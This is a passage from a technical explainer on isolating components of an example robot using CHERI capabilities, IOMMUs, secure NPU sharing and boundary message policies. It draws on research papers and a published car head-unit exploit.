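The two compartments share one stack to save memory. Amar and colleagues say a design built for speed should give each compartment its own stack so that the switcher would not have to erase memory on every call.

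### CHERIoT's trusted software and access to devices

CHERIoT has no MMU or MPU, so its separation depends on CHERI and a small amount of trusted software. The switcher, the most privileged part of that software that keeps running after start-up, is short enough for an expert to read line by line. Amar and colleagues report that it has about 355 instructions, up from fewer than 200 in Microsoft's earlier description.

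Besides the switcher, the trusted computing base includes a start-up loader of 1,900 lines, a memory allocator of 3,100 and a scheduler of 1,600. The designers limited what a flaw in each running part could do. The scheduler decides which task runs next, so an attacker who controlled it could stop the wheel driver from running but couldn't read its data. A flaw in the allocator could expose or corrupt memory on the shared heap. The loader has full rights, but it runs only at start-up and then erases itself. Formal verification of the trusted software was still under way in 2025, so the software lacked the kind of proof that seL4 has.

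A capability can also cover a device. On most microcontrollers, software controls a motor or a radio by writing to particular memory addresses. In ordinary C, any code can turn such an address into a pointer, but on CHERIoT that pointer would have no tag. The loader instead gives each compartment capabilities for only the devices it needs. In the robot, the wheel driver would get the motor controls and the message reader would get the connection to the main chip. Because developers fix the compartments and their connections when they build the software, a tool can check them automatically.

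CHERIoT controls interrupts in a similar way. An interrupt is a signal that makes the processor pause its current work, for example to run the motor software on time. Ordinary compartments can switch interrupts off only by calling functions that the developers have marked for that purpose, and an auditor can find all of those functions before the robot ships.

### Restarting a failed CHERIoT compartment

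If a compartment traps, the switcher runs that compartment's error handler. If the compartment has no handler, the call ends and the caller receives an error code (Vijayaraghavan, 2025, *Rigorous Hardware Software Codesign for Secure Compartmentalization on Embedded Devices*). For more serious faults, the handler can restart the compartment by blocking new calls, ending those in progress, releasing its memory and restoring its original data.

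Amar and colleagues tested this on a small connected device with 13 compartments and 243 KB of memory in use. They deliberately crashed its network software, which restarted in 0.27 seconds. The application then needed another 12 seconds to reconnect to its server, because the 33 MHz test processor had no encryption hardware. The example robot would travel about 40 cm during the restart and 18 metres while reconnecting. The robot's maker would have to decide whether it should keep moving for that long without a connection.

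### What CHERI leaves open

CHERI doesn't detect logic errors, because they can occur without a forbidden memory access. If the planner confuses centimetres with millimetres, every pointer it uses may still be valid. A compartment can confine an attacker who exploits such an error, but the planner will still produce a bad route.

CHERI compartments, like other kinds, don't stop harmful calls that the rules permit. The hijacked message reader could also pass the wheel driver a pointer to a buffer and then free the buffer while the wheel driver was using it, which would cause a trap. CHERIoT lets the wheel driver place a temporary claim on the buffer to keep it from being freed, but the driver's programmer has to remember to add the claim.

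Capabilities also do not hide timing differences, which an attacker can use as a side channel. The Morello proof covers what instructions do but not how long they take, and Amar and colleagues assume that CHERIoT hardware has no side channels. A small microcontroller does have fewer caches and other shared parts for an attacker to measure than a processor like Morello.

An attacker may also use up resources that compartments share. CHERIoT can give each compartment a memory quota so that no single compartment takes the whole heap. But capabilities control access to addresses, not processor time. Amar and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can repeatedly trigger the same fault may keep a compartment restarting forever. If the wheel driver depends on that compartment, the robot may have to stop even though the attacker has gained no new access.

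As with an MMU, CHERI's checks on the processor don't automatically cover accelerators and other devices that use DMA.

### CHERI hardware on sale in late 2026

A robot maker can now buy CHERI hardware, but the choice is narrow.

| Product | What it is | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Morello | Arm's experimental board, with a processor based on its Neoverse N1 | Distributed to companies and universities for evaluation |
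| ICENI | SCI Semiconductor's CHERIoT microcontroller, running at up to 250 MHz | First chips made, production increasing |
| Sonata | lowRISC's development board, which uses an FPGA to imitate a CHERIoT chip | On sale to developers |
| X730 | Codasip's design for a larger RISC-V processor | Available for chip makers to license, with an evaluation kit |

Morello let researchers test CHERI on a fast processor, including in a trial of vehicle telematics, but it was a prototype for evaluation. ICENI is the closest to a part that a robot maker could put in a product. eeNews Europe's *First CHERI RISC-V embedded chip and Early Access Programme* (October 2024) reported that ICENI was expected to be available in 2025 and that an extended-temperature version was intended for cars. The first chips arrived later than that, according to CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (March 2026), written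 by a co-founder of SCI.

By September, SCI had orders worth more than £2 million and had raised £5 million to speed up production, according to Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026). *CHERI Products*, a list from the CHERI Alliance, the industry group that promotes the technology, marks SCI's ICENI chips as released. But in November, Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026) described the company as still developing them. A maker planning to use the chips in thousands of robots should therefore confirm the supply first.

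The X730 is further from use in a robot. The CHERI Alliance certified the design in March 2026 (CHERI Alliance, *X730*), but a chip maker still has to build it into a chip. RISC-V International's *Codasip platform accelerates CHERI adoption* (2025) describes Codasip's development kit as pre-silicon hardware. In April 2026, Codasip announced that it would also offer complete CHERI systems-on-chip (Cox, 2026, *Codasip Shifts Focus to Cyber-Resilient SoCs, Divests Low-End RISC-V Business*). None of the products in the table is a robot computer comparable to NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, so the example robot could more realistically use CHERI in its motor microcontroller than on its main chip.

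### Operating systems and use in products

The CHERI Alliance lists released versions of four operating systems: CheriBSD (based on FreeBSD), CHERI Linux, seL4 and CHERIoT RTOS. It lists FreeRTOS as in development, and Android also has a version for Morello. CheriBSD is mature enough that the CHERI Research Centre at Cambridge runs its public website on it, using a Morello computer and a web server divided into compartments.

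Linux matters more for robots, and the Centre describes the work to support CHERI in Linux as recent and still in progress. Even when that work is finished, a robot maker would need to recompile its drivers, ROS 2 and AI software, and then decide where to put the compartments. RISC-V International is also still standardising its CHERI extension. Until it finishes, software written for one company's CHERI chip may need changes to run on another's.

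No manufacturer appears to have announced a robot or vehicle that ships with a CHERI processor. According to DSIT's study, the technology was likely to reach small embedded devices first, because their processors are simpler and cheaper and many have less old software to convert. Cars were likely to take longer, because carmakers depend on many suppliers, must satisfy different regulators and have a lot of existing software to update.

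## Containing AI accelerators and other devices that access memory directly

MPUs, page tables and CHERI capabilities check requests from the main processor. Accelerators, modems and camera interfaces read and write memory by DMA, which bypasses these checks. In the hypervisor example, an attacker with root in the assistant's virtual machine could not write to the planner's speed limit at 5 GB, because the processor's second-stage page table had no entry for that address. But if the attacker can make the accelerator write there, the write bypasses that table. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why second-stage page tables alone cannot protect a model's memory.

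### The path of one inference job

An inference job is one run of a model on one set of inputs. The example robot's perception stack runs one for every camera image, about every 33 milliseconds. The driver's six steps below follow the sequence that Wang and colleagues describe for an NPU. A wrong address at any step could affect another compartment.

| Step | What happens | What a wrong address could do |
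|---|---|---|
| 1. Capture | The camera interface writes an image into a buffer by DMA | Overwrite another compartment's memory with image data |
| 2. Request | Perception gives the driver the addresses of the image, the model and a buffer for results | Make the driver use memory that perception may not access |
| 3. Preparation | The driver writes a list of commands and sets which memory the accelerator may use | Open another compartment's pages to the accelerator |
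| 4. Launch | The driver puts the location of the command list into the accelerator's control registers | Start commands that an attacker has prepared |
| 5. Calculation | The accelerator reads the model and image and writes the results by DMA | Read or write beyond the job's buffers |
| 6. Completion | The accelerator signals that it has finished, and the driver releases the buffers | Send a late write into memory that now belongs to another program |

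The driver usually has far broader rights than the program making the request, so at step 2 it can become a confused deputy. It has to check that all three addresses belong to perception before using them.

Step 5 can go wrong even if the driver is correct. In *Adaptive CHERI Compartmentalization for Heterogeneous Accelerators*, Cheng, Markettos and colleagues (2025) warn that an accelerator may produce arbitrary addresses if it calculates them from unchecked input. Particular inputs caused memory errors, such as buffer overflows, in most of the accelerators they tested. The danger is probably smaller for an ordinary language model, which uses its parameters in a fixed order whatever the user types. But many accelerators are programmable, so an attacker who can submit a job may be able to choose the code that runs. In Cheng and colleagues' example, a malicious job on a video decoder copies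 the screen from somebody else's confidential call.

### The attack on the Unisoc modem

Kaspersky ICS CERT's *God Mode On* (2025) shows on real car hardware how much an attacker can gain from a device that shares memory with the main processor. The attack targets the Unisoc UIS7862A, a system-on-chip in the head units that run the central display in some Chinese cars. The chip contains a mobile modem, which has its own processor and operating system, and an application processor that runs Android.

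The researchers found a flaw in the modem's handling of 3G messages that let them run code on the modem remotely, before the mobile network's security measures took effect. The modem had its own processor and operating system, but it was poorly isolated because it shared physical memory with the Android processor. The researchers found two ways to get from the modem to the Android processor.

One route was through the modem's MPU. Code running on the modem could change the MPU's settings, so the researchers gave themselves access to Android's kernel. The other was through a DMA controller that the modem's operating system never used. The controller was off, but software on the modem could turn it on and use it to overwrite part of the kernel. Either route gave them complete control of Android without any action by the driver, which they demonstrated by running the video game Doom on the car's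 display.

Software updates can fix the 3G flaw and protect the MPU's settings. According to Kaspersky ICS CERT, updates cannot close the route through the DMA controller, which Unisoc can fix only in future batches of the chip. The researchers did not reach the steering or brakes, but they suggest that an attacker might affect other control units if the car's gateway were badly configured, as it was in the Nissan Leaf.

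Chip designers need to put the limit on a device's memory access outside that device, where its own software cannot change it. The limit also has to cover every part of the chip that can send requests to memory, including parts the finished product doesn't use. If the product doesn't use a controller, start-up software should be able to lock it off until the next reset. Kaspersky ICS CERT leaves open whether other chips have the same weakness, so a robot maker would need to ask its own supplier.

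### How an IOMMU limits a device

An IOMMU is a limit of this kind. It sits between devices and memory and checks each DMA request in four steps:

1. The request arrives with a stream identifier, a number that shows which device sent it.
2. The IOMMU uses the number to find that device's entry in a table. The entry points to a set of page tables, much like those that an MMU uses for a process.
3. The page tables translate the address in the request into a real memory address and specify whether the device may read or write there.
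4. If the page tables have no entry for the address, or the entry doesn't permit the access, the IOMMU blocks the request and reports a fault.

Suppose the robot's camera interface is stream 3 and its accelerator is stream 7. The tables for stream 3 contain only the image buffers, which the camera may write. The tables for stream 7 contain the same image buffers and the perception model, both read-only, and a results buffer that the accelerator may write. Neither set includes the planner's page at 5 GB, so a write to that page from either device fails. This holds whether the write came from a bug, a malicious job or a hijacked driver, as long as the driver cannot edit the tables.

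The protection therefore depends on who can edit the IOMMU's page tables. On an ordinary Linux system the kernel can, so an attacker with root could add the planner's page to stream 7. In a robot with several virtual machines, the hypervisor has to keep control of the IOMMU. In *FlexServe*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a small monitor that keeps this control on an Arm chip, where the IOMMU is called an SMMU. The monitor hides the SMMU's control registers from Linux. When Linux tries to change them, the processor transfers control to the monitor, which removes any entry that would let a device reach protected memory. Linux rarely needs to change the registers that locate the page tables, so the monitor adds little delay.

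An IOMMU also grants access only in whole pages, so a device may be able to write past the end of its buffer. A camera image of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels at 3 bytes per pixel takes up 6,220,800 bytes, or 1,518.75 pages of 4,096 bytes. The IOMMU must grant access to all 1,519 pages, so the camera can also write to the last 1,024 bytes of the final page. If the kernel has put something else there, the IOMMU won't protect it. The simple remedy is to leave the rest of the page empty, which wastes some memory.

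### How IOMMU protection fails

The most basic failure occurs when a device's memory accesses don't go through an IOMMU. Cheng and colleagues note that IOMMUs take up chip area and slow down memory access, so many embedded systems leave them out, and then a device can reach all of memory, including the operating system. Small chips can use a simpler circuit called an IOPMP, which checks device accesses against a short list of address ranges, as an MPU does for a processor. But checking every range at once takes a lot of hardware, and some versions support fewer than 20 ranges.

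Devices can also share a stream identifier. The IOMMU then treats them as one device and gives each access to the other's memory. The same problem arises within an accelerator if perception and the assistant both send it work under stream 7, because the IOMMU cannot distinguish requests from their jobs. Either the driver must change the page tables between jobs, or the chip must attach a second identifier to each job.

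Default settings are another weak point. Some systems let requests through unchecked when a stream has no entry in the table, so that unconfigured devices still work. The IOMMU may also be inactive after power-on until software sets it up. A designer who wants fail-safe defaults has to block streams without an entry and keep devices from using DMA until the tables are ready.

The last failure concerns timing. An IOMMU caches recent translations because looking them up in memory each time would be slow. When a driver releases a buffer, the kernel has to delete the page-table entry and clear the cached copy. If the kernel gives the page to the planner before clearing the copy, the accelerator can still write to that page for a short time. Clearing the cache after every release is slow, so an operating system may wait and clear it once for several releases. This makes the machine faster but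 leaves stale translations in place for longer.

### Three ways to share an accelerator

Even a perfectly configured IOMMU protects only main memory. The example robot's perception stack and voice assistant both need the accelerator, and they could affect each other inside it. The designer can give each compartment its own accelerator, let the compartments take turns on one, or divide one into hardware partitions.

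| Arrangement | What the compartments still share | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One accelerator each | Main memory and the connections to it | Extra hardware, some of which will often be idle |
| Time slices | The whole accelerator, though not at the same moment | Clearing and waiting between jobs |
| Hardware partitions | Usually memory bandwidth, power and the driver | Needs support in the chip, and unused capacity may be hard to lend |

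Giving perception and the assistant separate accelerators isolates them most clearly, but a robot with only one accelerator cannot reserve it for perception without making the assistant very slow. Wu and colleagues ran an eight-billion-parameter language model on a small Arm board and measured how long it took to process a 128-token prompt, which it must do before it can begin to answer. This took 1.94 seconds with the NPU and 30.06 seconds with the CPU alone.

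When subsystems share an accelerator in time slices, one may be able to read data another left behind. The accelerator's registers, caches and, often, small working memory may still hold part of the last camera image when the assistant's job begins. The IOMMU can't block the job from reading this data, because those reads don't involve a request to main memory. Something the assistant doesn't control must clear the data between users. It must also clear buffers in main memory before another user gets them.

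Taking turns also lets one compartment delay another. Suppose the accelerator cannot interrupt a job once it has started, and an attacker who controls the assistant submits one that lasts 200 milliseconds. Perception would miss about six images, and at full speed the robot would travel 30 centimetres in that time. A limit on how long each job may run would prevent this, as would an accelerator that can stop a job partway through. Delays can also reveal information. An attacker who measures how long the assistant's jobs wait might learn when perception is busy, and so perhaps when many objects are in view.

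Hardware partitions reduce waiting because two jobs can run at the same time on different parts of the accelerator. NVIDIA lists one such partitioning feature, Multi-Instance GPU, in the Jetson Thor's specifications. A robot maker would still need to know whether each partition has its own stream identifier, how the partitions share caches and memory bandwidth, and whether a crash in one can force them all to reset. Partitions may also share a driver and firmware, so an attacker who took over either could move from one partition to another.

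### Switching an NPU between protected and ordinary use

Two research systems from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, TZ-LLM and FlexServe, show how to make time slices secure and fast. Both were designed for phones and use Arm TrustZone's secure world to protect a language model from a hijacked operating system. FlexServe also protects the user's data while the model processes it. A robot designer mainly needs to protect the rest of the system from the model, but both purposes require an accelerator that can switch from one piece of software to another without carrying over access rights or data.

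The obvious method is to give each side a full driver and detach the NPU from one side before attaching it to the other. Wang and colleagues found that this switch took 32 milliseconds on a Rockchip NPU, almost all the time the example robot has for one image. The method would also add an estimated 60,000 lines of driver and supporting Linux code to the protected side.

TZ-LLM avoids this by splitting the driver's work. The ordinary Linux driver continues to handle power and decide whose turn it is. A second driver of about 1,000 lines, on the protected side, only prepares and launches protected jobs. When a protected job's turn comes, the small driver switches the NPU in a fixed order:

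1. It blocks Linux from the NPU's control registers and redirects the NPU's completion signals to the protected side.
2. It waits for any ordinary job to finish.
3. It gives the NPU access to protected memory and starts the protected job.

If the second and third steps were reversed, an ordinary job still running could read the protected memory. Blocking the registers first also prevents Linux from starting another job during the wait. Since the protected side doesn't trust Linux's scheduling, the small driver checks that it prepared each job, that the job hasn't already run and that the job is next in sequence.

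Wang and colleagues tested TZ-LLM with a language model on the protected side and an object detector or image classifier on the ordinary side, a workload similar to the example robot's. Compared with ordinary sharing of the NPU, switching it between the two sides slowed the vision models by at most 3.8% and the language models by at most 3.0%. These figures are for average throughput, which can hide long delays to individual images, so a robot designer would also need to know the longest such delay.

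FlexServe uses a single NPU driver. While the NPU is in protected mode, the monitor moves the driver's code and data into a sandbox that Linux cannot reach, and restricts the NPU's page tables to protected memory. The NPU therefore can't copy the model or the user's data into memory that Linux can read. Other devices have separate page tables, and the monitor keeps protected pages out of them. Before returning memory to Linux, the system fills it with zeros.

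According to Wu and colleagues, changing the NPU's mode takes 0.21 milliseconds. The example robot could switch to the assistant and back for every image and lose about 1% of its time, not counting any wait for a job to finish. FlexServe generated text 3% more slowly on average than an unprotected system.

A robot maker couldn't copy either design unchanged. Neither design tries to prevent denial of service (attacks that only stop or delay the protected work), and in TZ-LLM the untrusted Linux driver decides when protected jobs run. That is acceptable if the goal is to keep a model secret, but if perception were on the protected side, an attacker who controlled Linux could stop it from running. The robot's hypervisor, or other software that the assistant cannot influence, would have to take over the scheduling. FlexServe also saves time by turning off part of its protection when no protected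 model is active, whereas the robot's planner needs protection whenever the robot is on.

Neither system defends against side channels. In TZ-LLM, Linux can measure how long each protected job takes, which might reveal the model's structure but not its parameters.

### Isolating the GPU driver

A GPU's driver is usually much larger than an NPU's. *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments* (Metzger, Markettos et al., 2025) cites a GPU driver in Linux with more than three million lines of code. All the major operating systems run the low-level part of the GPU driver with full kernel privileges, so a flaw in it can give an attacker control of the whole machine. The paper also cites Google's count of privilege-escalation flaws that attackers used against Android before a fix was available. Four of the nine recorded in 2023 were in GPU drivers.

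Metzger and colleagues moved the driver for an Arm Mali GPU out of the kernel and into an ordinary process. The driver also managed the GPU's page tables, so an attacker who took it over could still have mapped the kernel's memory into the GPU and changed it from there. To prevent this, they gave control of the page tables to a small, separately vetted part of the kernel and blocked the driver from the registers that control them. Short pieces of driver code that must respond quickly to the GPU's signals stayed in the kernel, inside a restricted environment.

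They tested this arrangement on the Morello board, then tested a second version with the driver in a CHERI compartment. This let the driver and the programs using it share an address space, which made calls between them faster.

| Driver's location | Average extra time, computing | Worst case, computing | Average extra time, graphics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 7.9% | 48.2% | 5.5% |
| CHERI compartment | 6% | 36.6% | 5% |

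The average overheads are small for such a large reduction in privilege, and they weaken the old argument that drivers must run in the kernel to be fast. The worst case matters more to a robot designer. If perception's GPU job normally takes 20 milliseconds, an extra 7.9% brings it to 21.6 and an extra 48.2% to 29.6. Both are within the robot's limit of 33 milliseconds, but the second leaves little time for anything else. The overhead depends partly on how often a program sends work to the GPU, so a designer could reduce it by sending fewer, larger jobs.

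Most of the benefit in this experiment came from moving the driver, which a maker can do without CHERI hardware. In the CHERI version, programs share an address space, which may leave them open to attacks on speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before confirming they are needed and leaves traces that another program can measure. The researchers propose a small change to the processor to prevent this.

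### Extending CHERI to accelerators

A CHERI processor's precise bounds offer little protection if an accelerator beside it can write anywhere in memory. The accelerator could even overwrite a stored capability and give a program on the processor more access than it should have. Morello prevents this by blocking accelerators from writing valid capabilities, but this restriction doesn't control which ordinary data they can access.

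Cheng and colleagues designed a circuit called CapChecker that applies capabilities to an accelerator without changing the accelerator. CapChecker sits between the accelerator and memory, like an IOMMU, but checks individual buffers instead of pages. Before a job starts, the processor sends CapChecker a capability for each buffer that the job needs. The example robot's perception job could need read-only capabilities for the image and the model, and a writable one for the results. Each memory request includes the number of its job and buffer. CapChecker looks up the matching capability and blocks the request if it is out of bounds or lacks permission. It also clears the validity tag on anything the accelerator writes, so the accelerator can't create a capability.

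With CapChecker, the camera image that needed 1,519 pages would need only one capability. CHERI rounds the bounds of a buffer this large, so the driver would still have to leave some memory empty after the image. The shorter list could help AI considerably, since one buffer may hold many megabytes of model parameters. An IOMMU can shorten its list by using larger pages, but its protection then becomes less precise.

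CapChecker's precision also depends on the accelerator. If the accelerator has a separate connection for each buffer, CapChecker can identify which buffer a request is meant for. If all requests come through one connection, the driver must put the buffer's number in the top eight bits of the address, and an attacker who can manipulate addresses inside the accelerator may be able to change that number. A job could then access the wrong buffer among its own, but not another job's buffers.

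The team simulated 19 types of accelerator and estimated the circuit's size from an FPGA design. CapChecker slowed the work by 1.4% on average and added about 15% to the circuit area. Most of the individual slowdowns were below 5%. The main exception was a very short task that went from 3,863 to 5,020 clock cycles, or 30% longer, because the fixed time needed to set up the capabilities was a large share of the total.

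CapChecker isn't ready for the main AI chip in a robot. Cheng and colleagues excluded GPUs and other accelerators that allocate memory while they run, and assumed that the operating system, driver and hardware were trustworthy. Cheng's April 2026 presentation, *Towards Heterogeneous CHERI Compartmentalization*, still listed dynamic memory management as future work.

*All-Caps!* (Stark, Markettos and Moore, 2026) addresses another limit of CapChecker, the fixed size of its table, which has 256 entries in the prototype. A device could hold any number of ordinary CHERI capabilities, but only if the designer trusted its hardware to preserve their tags. The paper instead proposes capabilities that the system authenticates with a secret key. An untrusted device can store and pass on such a capability but cannot forge one without the key. Deleting a key cancels every capability made with it, so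 the system needs to keep only a short list of keys. The paper reports a working version, with operating system and device support, that reaches the hardware's maximum data rate.

### Putting CHERI inside a GPU

GPUs need their own solution because their programs calculate addresses in thousands of parallel threads. These programs are often written in languages based on C and C++ and have the same kinds of memory errors. In *CHERI-SIMT*, Naylor, Joannou and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier survey that found 13 buffer overflows in 175 GPU applications. They added CHERI to an open-source GPU design so that the GPU checks its own pointers.

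The main obstacle was register storage, because a GPU keeps a separate set of registers for each thread and a large GPU can have more than 250,000 threads. Capabilities are twice the size of plain pointers, so a straightforward design increased register storage by 103%. But neighbouring threads usually work on different parts of the same buffer, so their pointers have different addresses but the same bounds and permissions. The researchers reduced the increase to 14% by storing this shared information once for a group of threads. They forecast an increase of 7% if the compiler also limits how many registers can hold capabilities.

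*CHERI-SIMT report* (Naylor, Joannou and colleagues, 2025) states that the checks made programs 1.6% slower on average and that the test programs needed no changes to their source code. The team also rewrote the same programs in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors partly by checking bounds in software, and those bounds checks alone added 34%. On an FPGA, the logic of the circuit with hardware checks grew by about 18%.

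The prototype has only one GPU processing block, while a large commercial chip may have more than a hundred. It also has no caches, although the team argues that this doesn't affect the measured overhead of CHERI. The percentages could well be lower in a commercial GPU, because its many other circuits would make CHERI's additions a smaller share of the total, but no manufacturer has announced one with CHERI.

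The tests covered out-of-bounds accesses, so they are evidence of memory safety but not yet of isolation between compartments. In the example robot, such a GPU could stop a faulty perception program from reading past the end of an image into another buffer. Isolating the assistant's GPU jobs from those of the perception program would still require separate capabilities for each, a trusted program to issue them, and a way to clear the GPU between users.

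## Writing and checking the rules for what may cross a boundary

MPUs, page tables, capabilities and IOMMUs limit which memory and devices a compartment can reach, but they don't check what it sends through a channel it is allowed to use. The boundary policy sets the rules for those messages. For each channel, it must specify who may send to whom, the message format, the allowed values, how often messages may arrive and how old they may be. It must also specify who owns any shared memory, including DMA buffers, and what the receiver does with a message that breaks a rule.

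### A policy for the planner's orders to the wheels

In the example robot, the channel from the planner to motor control matters most, because a hijacked planner can hurt someone only through that channel. The numbers below are design choices for this invented machine.

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may send? | Only the planner |
| What is the format? | One message type, "set speed", exactly 12 bytes long, containing the type, speed, direction, sequence number and time of sending |
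| Which values? | Speed from 0 to 1.5 m/s and direction from −90 to +90 degrees. Speed may rise by at most 0.1 m/s per message but may fall by any amount |
| How often? | At most 20 messages a second, at least 40 milliseconds apart |
| How old? | No more than 100 milliseconds, and never a sequence number that motor control has already accepted |
| Who owns the memory? | The two sides share none. Motor control copies each message into its own buffer before checking it |
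| What happens on refusal? | Motor control drops the message, counts the refusal and keeps to the last accepted order, but stops the wheels if valid messages stop arriving |

Motor control has to apply these rules itself, since an attacker who takes over the planner can remove any checks there.

The limit on change applies only to increases in speed. A rise of 0.1 m/s in each message, at 20 messages a second, is an acceleration of 2 m/s², so the robot takes three-quarters of a second to reach full speed. If the same limit applied to braking, an emergency stop from full speed would take just as long, and the robot would travel more than half a metre before it stopped.

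Some of the rules depend on each other. Without the 40-millisecond gap between messages, an attacker could send 15 messages within a few milliseconds and raise the speed from 0 to 1.5 m/s, while staying within the limits of 20 messages a second and a 0.1 m/s change per message.

The age limit catches orders that a busy chip or a blocked link has delayed, since they may no longer suit the robot's position. It works only if the clocks on the two chips agree, and a hijacked planner can get around it by putting a false time on its messages. A new order may also be based on an old floor map, so the channel from perception to the planner needs its own age limit, counted from when the camera took the image.

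### A malformed message, a flood and a valid order

Suppose an attacker controls the planner and sends a 40-byte message. Motor control checks the length first and drops the message before any other code reads it. This check guards against memory errors like the one in the Nissan Leaf's microcontroller. A 12-byte message with a speed of 3.0 m/s passes the length check but fails the range check.

Next, the attacker sends 5,000 well-formed messages a second. Motor control accepts at most 20 of them but must still check the rest. If each check takes 10 microseconds, checking them all uses 5% of the microcontroller's time, and 100,000 messages a second would use all of it. Motor control should therefore collect messages on a fixed schedule, such as one every millisecond, instead of interrupting its work whenever one arrives. It then checks at most 1,000 messages a second, however many the planner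 sends.

In the final case, the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s towards a person standing 2 metres ahead. The attacker sends "straight ahead, 1.5 m/s". The sender, length, values, timing and age are all correct, so motor control accepts the order. It accepts about 26 more before the robot hits the person 1.3 seconds later.

Some designers accept this gap deliberately. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues assumed in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that an authorised user of a military drone may give any command, including one that crashes it. Their rules therefore required commands to be well formed and to come from an authorised user. In a warehouse, no user should be able to make a robot run into people, so the robot's designer can add a rule about a command's physical effect.

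### How attackers misuse an interface

A sound policy can still fail because of mistakes in the code that receives the messages. *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2022) studies flaws that let a hijacked compartment attack another through a channel it is allowed to use. The paper sorts them into three classes: leaked data, corrupted data, and errors in timing or order.

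Unchecked lengths and pointers belong to the second class. The image program ImageMagick uses a library called Ghostscript, which earlier researchers had put in a sandbox because it is prone to serious flaws. But ImageMagick gave the library a function for sending messages back, and that function used the addresses and length supplied by the library without checking them. An attacker who hijacked Ghostscript could therefore write outside the sandbox at will.

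CHERI's pointer checks can block many such attacks, but the receiver must still check its inputs. Amar and colleagues advise first confirming that a pointer is valid, covers enough memory and has the right permissions, then checking the data itself. Only the application's programmers can write the second check, since only they know what a sensible floor map looks like.

An attacker may also change data after the receiver has checked it. Suppose perception and the planner share memory, and the planner confirms that the floor map's stated size is 40,000 bytes. Before the planner copies the map, a hijacked perception stack changes the size to 4 million, and the planner writes far past the end of its own buffer. The planner can prevent this by copying first and then checking the copy, which perception can't reach.

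Even a safebox can become a confused deputy. Several research systems put a web server's secret keys and encryption code in a safebox. Lefeuvre and colleagues tested two places to draw that boundary in the OpenSSL library and found flaws at both that let a hijacked caller extract the keys. In one case, the caller could choose the addresses the encryption code used for its data and key. The encryption code had permission to read the secret keys, and it didn't check whether the caller should be allowed to direct it to them.

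Capabilities make this kind of attack harder because a program has to specify which capability it is using for each action (Chisnall, 2025). CHERIoT, which Chisnall helped design, applies this idea to memory quotas. A service can require each caller to supply a capability for the caller's own quota, so a hostile caller that makes thousands of requests uses up only its own memory. If the caller lends the capability for a single call only, nobody can later trick the service into using that caller's quota for someone else.

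CHERIoT also lets a service give its caller a sealed record, such as the state of a network connection. The caller can store the record and hand it back, but can't read or change it. When the caller returns the record, the service only has to check that it can unseal it, instead of doing the much harder job of checking its contents.

### How common interface flaws are

To count these flaws, Lefeuvre and colleagues built a tool called ConfFuzz. It runs an ordinary program, treats one part of it as hijacked, and alters the data that part exchanges with the rest. A separate error detector reports when the rest of the program reads or writes memory wrongly. ConfFuzz then removes duplicate crashes and finds the smallest set of changes that causes each remaining one.

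ConfFuzz was applied to 39 combinations of 25 widely used applications and 36 interfaces. In some, the hijacked part was a component that a designer might put in a sandbox, while in others it was the program around a component that a designer might put in a safebox.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Crashes | 15,371 |
| Separate flaws | 629 |
| Flaws in sandbox cases | 379 |
| Flaws in safebox cases | 250 |
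| Combinations in which ConfFuzz found no flaw | 3 of 39 |
| Combinations with at least one flaw that allowed a forbidden write | More than 75% |
| Read flaws that let the attacker choose the address | More than 70% |

Every safebox case had at least one flaw that let an attacker read from an address of their choice, which defeats the purpose of a safebox.

The complexity of the data crossing an interface mattered more than the number of functions, which did not predict the number of flaws. For example, the Apache web server can convert text through an add-on module that uses a small library. The module's interface has one function, but that function passes a structure of more than 75 fields, many of them pointers to the server's internal data. ConfFuzz found 71 flaws there, about 5.5 times as many as at the library's interface. This supports putting the example robot's boundary where only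 a simple floor map crosses it.

Two of the interfaces without flaws only sent data out, for example to a logging library that returned nothing to the program. A robot's designer can copy this pattern for logs, but it protects only the sender. A planner that sends one-way orders to the wheels can still attack motor control.

Bad data can also pass through a component that hasn't been hijacked. In about a third of the sandbox cases, the hijacked component crashed more than one other component. The download tool curl, for instance, passed corrupted data from one library straight to its encryption library. In the robot, perception could attack motor control in the same way if the planner copied an unchecked value from the floor map into its orders. Lefeuvre and colleagues recommend checking data as soon as it arrives, before the receiver acts on anything else in the message, including an error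 code. About 42% of the crashes needed more than one alteration, and in many of the sandbox cases the attacker used a false error code to steer the program towards the vulnerable code.

Most of the tested programs had no compartments at these boundaries. The study therefore shows what happens when developers add a boundary to old code without adding checks, and its results apply less to interfaces designed for hostile input. The count of 629 flaws is also incomplete, because ConfFuzz didn't test for leaks or for data that changes after a check, and some tests covered only a small part of an interface.

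Yongzhe Huang, Kaiming Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Understanding the Attack Surface in Device Driver Isolation Frameworks*, analysed the code of Linux drivers to see how a hijacked driver could attack the kernel after being isolated from it. They found an average of 33 flaws per driver in the interface between the driver and the kernel, and more than 100 in large drivers. Adding protections such as control-flow integrity, which restricts the order in which a driver's code can run, reduced the average only to about 28. Isolating drivers is still worthwhile, because they accounted for between 16% and 59% of reported Linux kernel vulnerabilities each year from 2014 to 2023. But a robot maker that moves its GPU driver out of the kernel should also expect to spend time securing the new interface.

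Programmers still fix most of these flaws by hand. In *Compartmentalization-Aware Automated Program Repair*, Hu, Sun and Olivier (2026) describe the flaws as one of the main obstacles to wider use of compartments. They are building a system in which ConfFuzz finds a flaw, a language model writes a fix, and ConfFuzz attacks the program again in case the fix is only partial. A program that rejects an empty pointer, for example, may still crash when it receives a pointer to memory that doesn't exist. The team tells the language model which compartments trust each other and how the bad data reached the fault, because models' training data includes little compartmentalised software. As of March 2026, they had tried the system on one sample flaw.

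### Generating the configuration from a model

The example robot needs only six channels, but someone still has to turn the policy into page tables, capabilities and message-handling code. A mistake in this step can allow communication that the policy forbids, because seL4 enforces whatever permissions it is given.

Cofer and colleagues described the whole system in AADL (Architecture Analysis and Design Language), which records processors, buses, programs and the connections between them. Three tools worked from that model, so the team did not have to copy the policy by hand.

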